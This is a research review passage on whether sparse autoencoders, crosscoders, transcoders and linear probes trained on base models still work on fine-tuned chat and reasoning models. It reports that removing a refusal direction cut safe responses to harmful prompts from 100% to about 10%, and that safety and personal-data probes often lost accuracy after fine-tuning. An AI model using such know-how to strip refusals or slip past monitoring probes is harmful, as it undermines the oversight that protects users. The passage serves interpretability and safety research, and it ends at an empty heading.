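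The two SAEs had nearly the same effect on the loss at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but at layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised it much more. The same was true on answers that the model generated itself.

This study's scores can overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Its version of explained variance divides the error by the activation's total squared length, so reproducing the mean raises an SAE's score. In Dream's early layers, splicing in an SAE can lower the loss, which makes loss a poor guide to reconstruction there. But neither problem would make only the deepest layer look bad, so the failure at layer 27 is probably real.

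Ordinary language models plausibly behave the same way. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) summarises research that found fine-tuning often changes the upper layers most and leaves the lower ones largely intact.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. A Qwen-Scope SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained only about half of the variance in the chat version's activations, even at the correct hook point, before the model's final norm. Depth may not be the only cause, because the SAE was trained on pretraining text and Kazei studied the last token of chat prompts.

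### How much comes from the text and how much from the model

People who apply a base SAE to a chat model usually apply it to conversations, so both the model and the text change. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the two changes separately in six models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). The team trained TopK SAEs on 2 billion tokens of pretraining documents, one at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each base model's depth. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

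They then measured FVU in three steps:

1. The base model reading pretraining text, as in training.
2. The base model reading conversations. FVU rose by about 5%.
3. The chat model reading conversations. FVU rose by another 2–3%.

The total increase was 7–8%. SAEs trained on the chat model and conversations did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even though they were trained on a quarter as much data. With equal data, the gap might have been larger.

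On these figures, changing the text did more damage than changing the model. But the team did not test the chat model on pretraining text, so they could not check whether the order of the two changes matters. Kissane and colleagues tested that combination with Mistral, and changing the model alone raised FVU from 32% to 39%. How much of the damage comes from the text and how much from the model probably varies a lot between models.

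Base SAEs lost very little on Qwen2.5 at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' pretraining data. If they are right, transfer may become easier as developers put more chat data into pretraining, since base models will already resemble chat models.

They tested no layers past about three-quarters of the way through the network, so they would have missed a failure at the end like the one in Dream.

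### Different latents on the same tokens

A good reconstruction could mean only that fine-tuning had barely changed the activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this explanation by running 10 million tokens of pretraining text through the base and chat versions of each model. They kept only the tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13–17% of them, depending on depth, and calculated two ratios on these tokens.

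The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Both parts are averages over tokens. A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The intersection ratio divides the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 latents are active in each model, a ratio of 0.5 means about 67 are active in both, and 0.1 means about 18 are.

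So the SAE could reconstruct both activations, but often with different latents. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones.

The two ratios aren't enough to establish this. If two activations have the same length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length. An explained ratio of 0.5 then requires an error of only 10%, which is ordinary for an SAE. Low overlap also results partly from choosing the tokens where the models differ most. A TopK SAE has to pick exactly 100 latents, and a small change in the activation can swap many of the weakest.

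A rival explanation for the same numbers is that the SAE approximates new content with latents it already has, as in the earlier example of a new direction that activated two familiar latents. The error would stay moderate and the set of active latents would change, as Galichin and colleagues observed, but the labels of those latents would be misleading.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. The partly random SAEs matched the fully trained ones on the model's loss after splicing. The best of them explained about 12–13% less variance, but came within 5% on tests of whether latents track known concepts. A good loss on a chat model is therefore weak evidence that any particular latent has kept its meaning.

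*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, using a linear autoencoder as a simplified model of an SAE. When training moves the directions that matter most for reconstruction, a frozen dictionary reconstructs activations less accurately, and adapting the dictionary can fix this. But the theory doesn't guarantee that individual latents stay organised as they were, even after reconstruction recovers.

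Some studies assume more than this. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks frozen SAE latents during fine-tuning and treats any change in them as a real change in the model's representations, because the SAE cannot have adapted. The activations must have changed, but a shift in their mean can push a latent over its threshold even when the change has nothing to do with the concept in that latent's label.

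### Testing latents through refusal

Refusal is a useful test because chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly do not. Galichin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B at layer 15. They calculated the chat model's refusal direction at the last token before the answer.

They then ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more strongly each one activated on harmful instructions, once using activations from the chat model and once using activations from the base model. From each ranking, they took the top latents and found the combination of their decoder vectors, with no negative weights, that was closest to the refusal direction.

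| Number of latents | Cosine, picked from chat activations | Cosine, picked from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were in both sets. The best combination of 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.17 with the refusal direction, even with negative weights allowed. Both sets had a higher cosine than that, but even the chat set captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26).

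The team then changed the chat model's activations along each combined direction. Removing the direction built from the 64 chat latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the base latents left about 70% of responses safe. When the model was given harmless prompts, adding the chat direction made it refuse about half of them, compared with fewer than 5% for the base direction.

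This is the best evidence for feature drift, because it shows that a base model's dictionary contains directions that control a behaviour the base model lacks. A researcher who uses a base SAE to study a chat model should therefore choose latents by running the chat model, since the latents that respond to harmful requests in the base model are mostly the wrong ones.

The chat prompts in this comparison used a chat template, but the base prompts did not, because base models have none. Some of the difference between the two sets of latents could therefore come from the template.

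Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well the whole dictionary preserves the refusal direction. They took Gemma Scope's base SAEs for layers 12 to 16 of the same model and trained copies further on conversations. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original after reconstruction by the base SAE, and 0.98 after reconstruction by the chat-tuned SAE.

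A cosine of 0.86 corresponds to an angle of about 31° and leaves 26% of the squared length in other directions, compared with 4% for the chat-tuned SAE. The base dictionary can therefore represent most of the refusal direction, but Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that this takes many latents. The SAE trained on the Pile in Kissane and colleagues' refusal study also needed many. A direction split among dozens of latents is hard to find by reading their labels.

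Yeo and colleagues describe the two SAEs' effects on the loss as similar, and loss recovered supports this: on answers written by the chat model, it was 98–99% for the base SAEs and 100% for the chat-tuned ones. But the rises in loss were quite different:

| Layer | Base SAE | Chat-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| 13 | 0.165 | 0.036 |
| 14 | 0.179 | 0.029 |
| 15 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
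| 16 | 0.128 | 0.028 |

The base SAEs raised the loss four to seven times as much. The intact model's loss was only 0.299, so the base SAE at layer 14 increased it by 60%. The further training changed both the model and the text that the SAEs were fitted to, so we can't tell from these figures which change mattered more.

### Looking for concepts that only the chat model has

A base SAE cannot reveal a concept that its dictionary lacks. To look for such concepts, researchers use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from both models at once. Each latent has a single strength f_j for a given token but two decoder vectors, one per model:

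base activation ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(base) + b(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(chat) + b(chat)

If a latent's base vector shrinks to zero while its chat vector stays long, the latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. Earlier work interpreted these "chat-only" latents as concepts that chat training had introduced.

Minder and colleagues found that most latents that appeared to be chat-only were not. They trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and it produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents. The penalty increases with the length of each decoder vector, so if a concept is weak in the base model, removing the base vector can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one latent in the chat model and different latents in the base model.

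To detect both problems, they measured how much of a chat-only latent is present in each model. For each model, they found the factor β that scales the latent's contribution, f_j · d_j(chat), to best fit the model's activations. The ratio β(base)/β(chat) should be near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. To find out which problem had occurred, they also ran this test separately on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its errors.

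Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed. The team then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. It found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. They included latents for several reasons to refuse a request, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings or experiences.

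These latents also affected behaviour. The team took activations from the base model, added the contributions of selected latents and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own using KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. They ranked 3,176 latents by how specific they were to the chat model. Over the first nine scored tokens of each answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%.

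Even adding the contributions of all the latents closed only 78% of the gap over those first tokens and 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct did slightly more to close the gap than the part it reconstructed. So a lot of what distinguishes the chat model is missing from the crosscoder's dictionary too.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only those tokens worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Plain documents, which base SAEs are trained on, contain no template tokens, so a base SAE's errors may be largest at those tokens, where much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour originates.

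Crosscoders can also miss real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) cites evidence that standard crosscoders favour shared features over features that exist in only one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several designs on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Two BatchTopK crosscoders, which differed in how many latents could be active, found a latent for the quirk in five and four of the models. The paper's new design, which reserves part of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, found one in all ten. The L1 version reports too many chat-only concepts and standard designs can overlook others, so the number that a crosscoder finds is not a good estimate of the true number.

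### Does fine-tuning reuse old features or add new ones?

Chat training may mostly reuse what the base model already has. SAEs trained on the base model generally reconstruct the chat model's activations well, which supports this view, as do the refusal experiments of Galichin and colleagues. They also cite research on reasoning models that traced backtracking, where a model stops and revises its approach, to a direction already present in the base model. In the OpenAI persona study by Wang and colleagues, latents from a base model's SAE also controlled misbehaviour in post-trained versions of GPT-4o.

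The other interpretation is that chat training also adds some directions that a base dictionary cannot represent. This is consistent with the improvement from 0.86 to 0.98 in the refusal direction, the failure at Dream's deepest layer, and the latents that only the chat model uses. If the new directions carry little of the variance and have little effect on most next-token predictions, missing them would barely change the standard scores.

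The crosscoder results are consistent with both readings. Suppose a base model uses a certain direction when it reads legal warnings, and the chat model also uses it when a user asks for something dangerous. A crosscoder could learn a separate latent for dangerous requests. The base model doesn't use the direction on those requests, so the latent's base vector would be zero and the latent would count as chat-only, even though the base model already uses the direction for legal warnings. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones that have become active in new contexts.

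A base SAE has the opposite limitation, because it can only use directions from the base model's dictionary. Its results will therefore always look like reuse to some degree. To decide between the readings, researchers would need to check whether the base model uses a supposedly new direction on any text.

Both readings may be partly right, and a researcher can use a base SAE without settling the question. If steering with a latent from the base SAE changes the chat model's behaviour, that direction matters in the chat model, regardless of how the latent is labelled. Not finding a latent for a concept is poor evidence that the chat model lacks the concept, because the SAE's dictionary may not include it.

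Even a successful steering test leaves some doubt about what a latent represents. In Kazei's experiment, the base SAE explained only half of the variance, yet steering with one of its latents changed the model's most likely first word into the opening of a refusal on all 30 questions tested. A probe's direction and a directly optimised one also turned most wrong answers into refusal openings, although the three directions were 50–81° apart. Only about a third of the openings led to actual refusals, the same share as when Kazei forced the model to begin with those words. The latent controls how the answer begins, but it may not be the direction the model normally uses to decide whether to refuse.

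Developers can avoid part of the problem by training SAEs on chat models from the start. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* does this for Qwen3, but its training text is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, rather than conversations. In Galichin and colleagues' tests, switching to conversations did more damage than switching models.

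## Do transcoders carry over to a fine-tuned model?

A transcoder trained on a base model can fail on the chat version in all the ways an SAE can. It can also fail because it imitates a particular MLP, and fine-tuning usually changes that MLP's weights. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to splice a base model's transcoders into its chat version and measure FVU and loss, as Kissane and colleagues did for SAEs. The evidence comes mainly from three 2026 studies of related questions: one on a reasoning model, one on models with edited facts, and one that changed only the transcoders' training text.

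### Two sources of error

Let x be an activation that enters an MLP in the fine-tuned model. The error of a frozen base transcoder is then

TC(x) − MLP_new(x) = [TC(x) − MLP_old(x)] + [MLP_old(x) − MLP_new(x)]

The first term is the transcoder's approximation error on the new inputs. It can grow when x differs from the training activations, for the same reasons an SAE's error can. The second term is the difference between the old and new MLP functions. It doesn't depend on the transcoder, so training a better transcoder on the base model can't reduce it.

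Suppose the fine-tuned MLP's output has a variance of 1, the transcoder's mean squared error on the base MLP is 0.20, and the mean squared difference between the base and fine-tuned MLPs' outputs is 0.15. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about 0.35. Halving the transcoder's error on the base MLP lowers the FVU to 0.25, and a transcoder that matched the base MLP perfectly would still leave an FVU of 0.15.

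A transcoder receives only the MLP's input, so if fine-tuning changed a single MLP and nothing before it, the transcoder for that layer would give exactly the same latents and output as before on every prompt. An SAE trained on the MLP's output would receive the new output, so its latents could change.

The type of weight change determines which inputs the transcoder becomes less accurate on. An MLP's output is W_out·h(x), plus a constant in some models, where h(x) is the vector of neuron activations. If fine-tuning adds a matrix ΔW to W_out, the output changes by ΔW·h(x). Small changes to all the weights will usually cause a small error on every token. But if ΔW is the product of two vectors, u·kᵀ, the output changes by u multiplied by k·h(x), which is zero when h(x) is perpendicular to k and large when they line up. An edit like this can therefore make a transcoder very inaccurate on a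 few prompts while barely changing its average error.

### Base MLPs inside a reasoning model

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied the second term directly in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. Their main pair of models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from the first. They built a hybrid by replacing only the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's, at all 28 layers.

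The hybrid also roughly indicates the best that base transcoders could do. A perfect base transcoder gives the same output as the base MLP, so using one at every layer would turn the reasoning model into this hybrid. Real transcoders would add approximation error.

On text written by the reasoning model, the base model's top next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's 39.2% of the time, and the hybrid's differed 28.5% of the time. All the changes outside the MLPs therefore removed only about a quarter of the disagreements.

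The team then trained a transcoder adapter, a small sparse network that runs alongside each base MLP and supplies what fine-tuning changed:

MLP_new(x) ≈ MLP_old(x) + T(x)

The adapter T has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary transcoder. Hu and colleagues trained the adapters for all layers together on about 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts. The training loss penalises active latents and any mismatch with the reasoning model's hidden states and predictions. They computed part of the loss by feeding activations from each model through the remaining layers of the other, which helps the adapters' output work with the layers that follow.

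With an average of 10 active latents per token at each layer, the adapters cut disagreement to 9.2%. Even an L0 of 0.1 gave 13.6%. Ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active latents, so the change in an MLP is much easier to describe than the whole MLP. But it has a large effect on what the model can do. These are averages over four maths and science benchmarks, using adapters with an L0 of 1.4:

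| Model | Accuracy | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 29.4% | 1,237 |
| Hybrid with retrained normalisation gains | 29.9% | 1,239 |
| Hybrid with only the adapters' template latents | 46.5% | 1,504 |
| Hybrid with full adapters | 55.2% | 7,216 |

Retraining the gains of the normalisation layers hardly helped, so a simple mismatch in scale between the old MLPs and the new attention doesn't explain the hybrid's poor performance. Adding back the template latents, which are active on the tokens that format the prompt, recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy but almost none of the long reasoning.

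The hybrid's results may overstate how much of the reasoning ability is in the MLPs. Fine-tuning adjusted the attention layers to work with the new MLPs, so the attention layers may work badly with the old ones. About 32% of the hybrid's answers broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2% of the reasoning model's. The experiment also replaced every MLP at once, so a base transcoder at a single layer should do much less damage. Training on long reasoning transcripts may also change MLPs more than ordinary chat training does.

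The function changes also affected text other than reasoning words. A language model sorted the adapters' latents by the text that activates them, and labelled about 48% as general language latents, such as those for punctuation, 37% as technical content, and only 9% as related to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models. Removing the general language latents changed the predictions about as much as removing the reasoning ones. So base transcoders may be inaccurate even where the model isn't visibly reasoning. But all the text came from reasoning transcripts, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary documents. Some of the latents may also reflect superficial changes, such as an MLP writing the same content in a slightly rotated direction.

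### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers use transcoders mainly to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced its next token on one prompt. The nodes are input tokens, active latents and possible outputs, and the edges measure how much each node directly contributes to another. To calculate the edges, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt.

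Transcoders never reconstruct the MLP's output perfectly, so the graph also includes error nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines these as the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that adding the errors back makes the replacement model match the original exactly, but only on the prompt the errors were computed on. The match is therefore guaranteed even if the transcoders were trained on a different model.

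Without the error nodes, the transcoder's output matches the original model poorly even in the setting it was trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that replacing all MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder preserved the model's top prediction on only about 50% of prompts. The latents of a cross-layer transcoder write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one.

When researchers use base transcoders on a chat model, the error nodes contain both terms of the error, including everything that fine-tuning changed in the MLPs' functions. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where their contributions come from. Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs in which error nodes have a lot of influence may miss important mechanisms.

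For example, about 1,100 tokens into a maths problem, the reasoning model had reached the correct answer, but its most likely next token was "Wait". In a graph drawn with the adapters, adapter latents that promote hesitation words contributed most to this prediction. Removing these and the template latents, together 2.5% of the total, cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. In a graph drawn with base transcoders, the contribution of these latents would be in the error nodes.

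A graph can also show a mechanism that the chat model no longer has. Suppose the base model's MLP adds 3 to a word's score, and fine-tuning removes this effect. The base transcoder's latent still contributes +3, so the error node must contribute −3 to bring the total to zero. Someone who follows the latents and ignores the error nodes would report a path that has no net effect.

Researchers already apply transcoders trained on a base model to its chat version. The *circuit-tracer* package, for example, includes a demonstration that does this with Gemma 2 2B. The transcoders that Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B were trained on the base model, so even with the right input normalisation they can't represent what chat training changed in the model's MLPs.

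One alternative is to draw the graph from the chat model's own MLP neurons, which avoids both terms of the error because nothing imitates the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used this approach on the chat version of Gemma 3 27B and found neurons related to distress and apology. However, a graph may need more neurons than transcoder latents to explain the same amount. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders left less unexplained than neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not.

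### A frozen transcoder after a factual edit

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) reports the most direct test of a frozen transcoder on changed weights. Friedman and Song edited facts stored in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, which makes small, targeted changes to MLP weights. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They drew attribution graphs before and after each edit with the same cross-layer transcoder, trained on the original model.

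They used two scores. The replacement score is the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that passes through latents and no error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens, averaged over all nodes with more weight on influential ones.

Across 20 edits, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. This is what one would expect from a narrow weight change, with the transcoder failing where the MLPs' functions changed and working as before elsewhere.

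The scores differ partly because errors compound along a path. If 9% of each node's input comes from error nodes, about 69% of the influence over four steps avoids them. If the share rises to 15%, only 52% does. The completeness score can therefore look fairly good even when the graph explains much less of the path.

Further training did not repair the transcoder. Friedman and Song trained it on the edited model's activations from Wikipedia text until its loss on similar text matched the original transcoder's loss on the original model. Every run met this condition at the first check, after about 181,000 tokens, but the replacement score hardly recovered. The edit had barely affected the model on general text, so the training had almost nothing to correct. These runs therefore provide little evidence about whether longer training on relevant prompts would work.

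Comparing latents before and after the edit was also misleading. Across 500 edits, about 94% of the latents in the edited model's graphs had been inactive in the original graphs, and 27% of the original latents had disappeared, which implies that the edited graphs had more than ten times as many latents. When the researchers ignored changes no larger than those on prompts about unrelated facts, only 14% of the latents in the edited graphs still counted as having increased.

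Some of the remaining latents made sense. After the Eiffel Tower edit, latents for Paris landmarks disappeared and latents for Rome and Italian history became active. But most of these were in layers 17 to 22, where only the inputs to the MLPs had changed, because MEMIT had edited only the MLPs in layers 3 to 10. Inside the edited layers, one latent with no clear meaning was among the top results for 12 of 25 edits to different facts, which suggests that it responded to the editing method rather than the fact.

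Friedman and Song confirmed that changing the selected latents could shift the answer in the original model, but this doesn't show that the latents keep their meaning after the model is edited.

Chat training changes far more weights than a single factual edit, so we can't use these numbers to predict how well base transcoders work on a chat model. When more facts were edited in the same model, the replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 for one fact to 0.36 for ten, then stayed near 0.35 up to 1,000. Completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, while active latents per token rose almost sevenfold.

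### A comparison that changed only the text

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, compared "base" transcoders with versions trained further on chat data. They trained both sets on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat model they were studying, so the comparison does not test transfer from a base model to its chat version. "Base" refers to the first round of training, on 10 billion tokens of web text from RedPajama-V2. They then trained the second set for one more pass on LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in the model's chat template.

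The MLPs never changed, so the second term of the error was zero for both sets. The comparison tests only whether chat text improves transcoders that were already trained on the right model.

The team used each set to draw attribution graphs of reasoning steps and trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps from the graphs. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the share of flagged steps that are incorrect at different levels of recall.

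| Task | Transcoder training text | AUC | AUPR | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | Web | 0.759 | 0.010 | 79.2% |
| Boolean logic | Web, then chat | 0.760 | 0.012 | 66.8% |
| Arithmetic | Web | 0.925 | 0.289 | 37.1% |
| Arithmetic | Web, then chat | 0.914 | 0.284 | 38.5% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | Web | 0.702 | 0.143 | 79.6% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | Web, then chat | 0.720 | 0.154 | 83.3% |

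The extra training made no consistent difference. The largest change was the lower false-positive rate on Boolean logic, but this is weak evidence. Only 0.2% of the Boolean logic steps were incorrect. The test set had roughly 50 incorrect steps, so the two or three hardest to detect determined the rate.

The classifier also used only summary statistics, such as the number of active latents and the average influence of error nodes, so it could perform equally well with transcoders that reconstruct chat activations badly, as long as correct and incorrect steps still produce different statistics. Zhao and colleagues say their result is consistent with Kissane and colleagues' finding that base SAEs work on chat models, but their result doesn't show whether base transcoders do.

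## Do probes keep working after the model is updated?

Frozen probes usually keep working when developers compress the model. The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed, and two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other. Duan found that small fine-tunes often made probes much less accurate. Tsatsos moved probes from base models to successors that had gone through far more training, and the probes' AUC hardly changed.

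### Small fine-tunes of chat models

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the paper calls the base models, although both are chat models. The results therefore cover further updates to a chat model, not the step from a base model to its chat version.

The probes used activations from the last token of each chat-formatted prompt, at six layers. The four tasks were recognising harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts written from templates), and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the last task refusal-compliance, because a model should refuse those prompts and answer the safe ones that resemble them.

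Duan then applied the frozen probes after each of twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Three were LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small addition to them. One adapter was for following general instructions, one for safety, and one for rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more merged these adapters into the weights. The last was QLoRA, here a safety adapter trained on a 4-bit version of the model.

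Duan trained five probes for each combination of model, task and layer, each on a different sample of the training data. This gave 2,520 cases, since three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
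| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the adapter is served. The table doesn't show that fine-tuning a quantised model is worse than fine-tuning the original. The rate for QLoRA is higher, but its row contains only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters.

The evidence is also narrower than 1,680 fine-tuning cases might sound, because they all come from four kinds of adapter on two models. Duan did check whether the result depended on a single training run. Across three safety adapters trained with different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

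### Some tasks were much more fragile than others

| Task | AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Drops of 0.05 or more, all updates | Same, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% | 31% |
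| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan's figures for each task include the quantised models, which make up a third of the cases and rarely caused a large drop. The last column excludes them and is calculated from the totals in the paper. After fine-tuning, more than four in five of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUC.

The recall figures use the threshold that gives 1% false positives after the update, so they measure lost separation between the classes. A small loss of AUC can mean a large loss of recall. If scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier examples, a fall in AUC from 0.946 to 0.922 lowers recall at 1% false positives from about 48% to 37%. This drop in recall is close to the median loss that Duan measured for harmful requests.

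Probes for personal data lost less recall at this strict setting, probably because their recall was lower to begin with. At 5% false positives they lost the most, 13.8 points. Individual values are noisy because most test sets had only about 150 negative examples, so one or two examples determine the threshold for 1% false positives.

The AUC scale exaggerates the differences between tasks. A 0.05 drop in AUC corresponds to losing about 35% of the class separation d′ for a probe that starts at 0.993, but only 19% for one that starts at 0.848. Personal data is still the most fragile task and refusal the least when measured by d′. Their median changes in AUC correspond to losing roughly 31% and 8% of d′, respectively.

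Duan suggests two reasons why probes for personal data are fragile. The model may represent fine details, such as whether a text contains a phone number, in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Also, one of the adapters directly changed how the model handles personal data. The second reason can't fully explain the fragility, because in a smaller test with three of the updates, these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under every one, including those aimed at safety. The refusal probes also stayed accurate after safety training, so training a behaviour doesn't always damage the matching probe.

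### Retrained probes recovered most of the loss

In 42 of the cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen ones had lost. The updated activations therefore still separated the two classes, but along a different direction from the one the frozen probe used. This is why Duan could repair frozen probes without new labels, by mapping the updated activations back.

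Duan also tested probes on the model's responses in 12 cases. These probes lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompts. A fine-tuned model writes responses differently, so a probe that monitors them may be applied to different text as well as a different model.

### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied each probe to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek's larger model R1.

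The probes learned to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest from its 250 safe ones. The safe prompts use the same alarming words, for example in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt it had not been trained on, and chose the layer using only the training prompts. He averaged activations over the last eight tokens and gave every model the raw text, without a chat template.

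| Base model | AUC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions. A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones.

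Tsatsos then repeated the test on OR-Bench, whose prompts the probes had not been trained on. The task was to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. The change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The XSTest results are less precise than they look. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes a loss of 0.045, which is more than Duan's median loss for LoRA. Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow, because the training sets for different tests overlap. The OR-Bench test is better evidence that the probes lost little, because it had 1,974 prompts and none of its intervals includes a loss larger than 0.026.

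An old probe can keep a stable AUC after an update and still do worse than a new one. In all eight cases, probes trained on the successor models scored higher than the original probes had on the base models. For example, the Qwen2.5-14B probe rose from 0.899 on the base model to 0.926 on the chat model, but a new probe trained on the chat model reached 0.951. The update had made the prompts easier to separate, and the old probe captured only about half of the improvement.

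### Rotation was a poor guide to accuracy

To test the prediction that a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the available separation, Tsatsos divided the d′ of each transferred probe by the d′ of a probe trained on the successor. On the distilled models, the probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the angles. On the chat models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less.

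The excess on the distilled models is only suggestive. Its p-value of 0.035 was computed from only four numbers, and the uncertainty for each model is about as large as the excess. If the excess is real, part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. Either way, the angle didn't predict the change in AUC, which was between −0.011 and +0.010 for the four largest rotations.

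To test whether safety training had moved the safety direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he split the groups of prompts into two arbitrary halves. The other three were based on whether a prompt opens with "How", whether some later word is capitalised, and whether the prompt is longer than the median.

Distillation rotated these directions by similar amounts. In three of the families, the safety direction moved slightly more than any of the 35 directions from arbitrary splits, and in the fourth it moved less than all of them. The direction for prompt length moved more than the safety direction in every family. A 30° rotation is therefore typical of how distillation changes directions in these models.

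In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also included four models, one from each family, that differed from their base models only by reinforcement learning. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these models out because the probes kept working only because the activations had barely changed.

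### Thresholds moved when AUC did not

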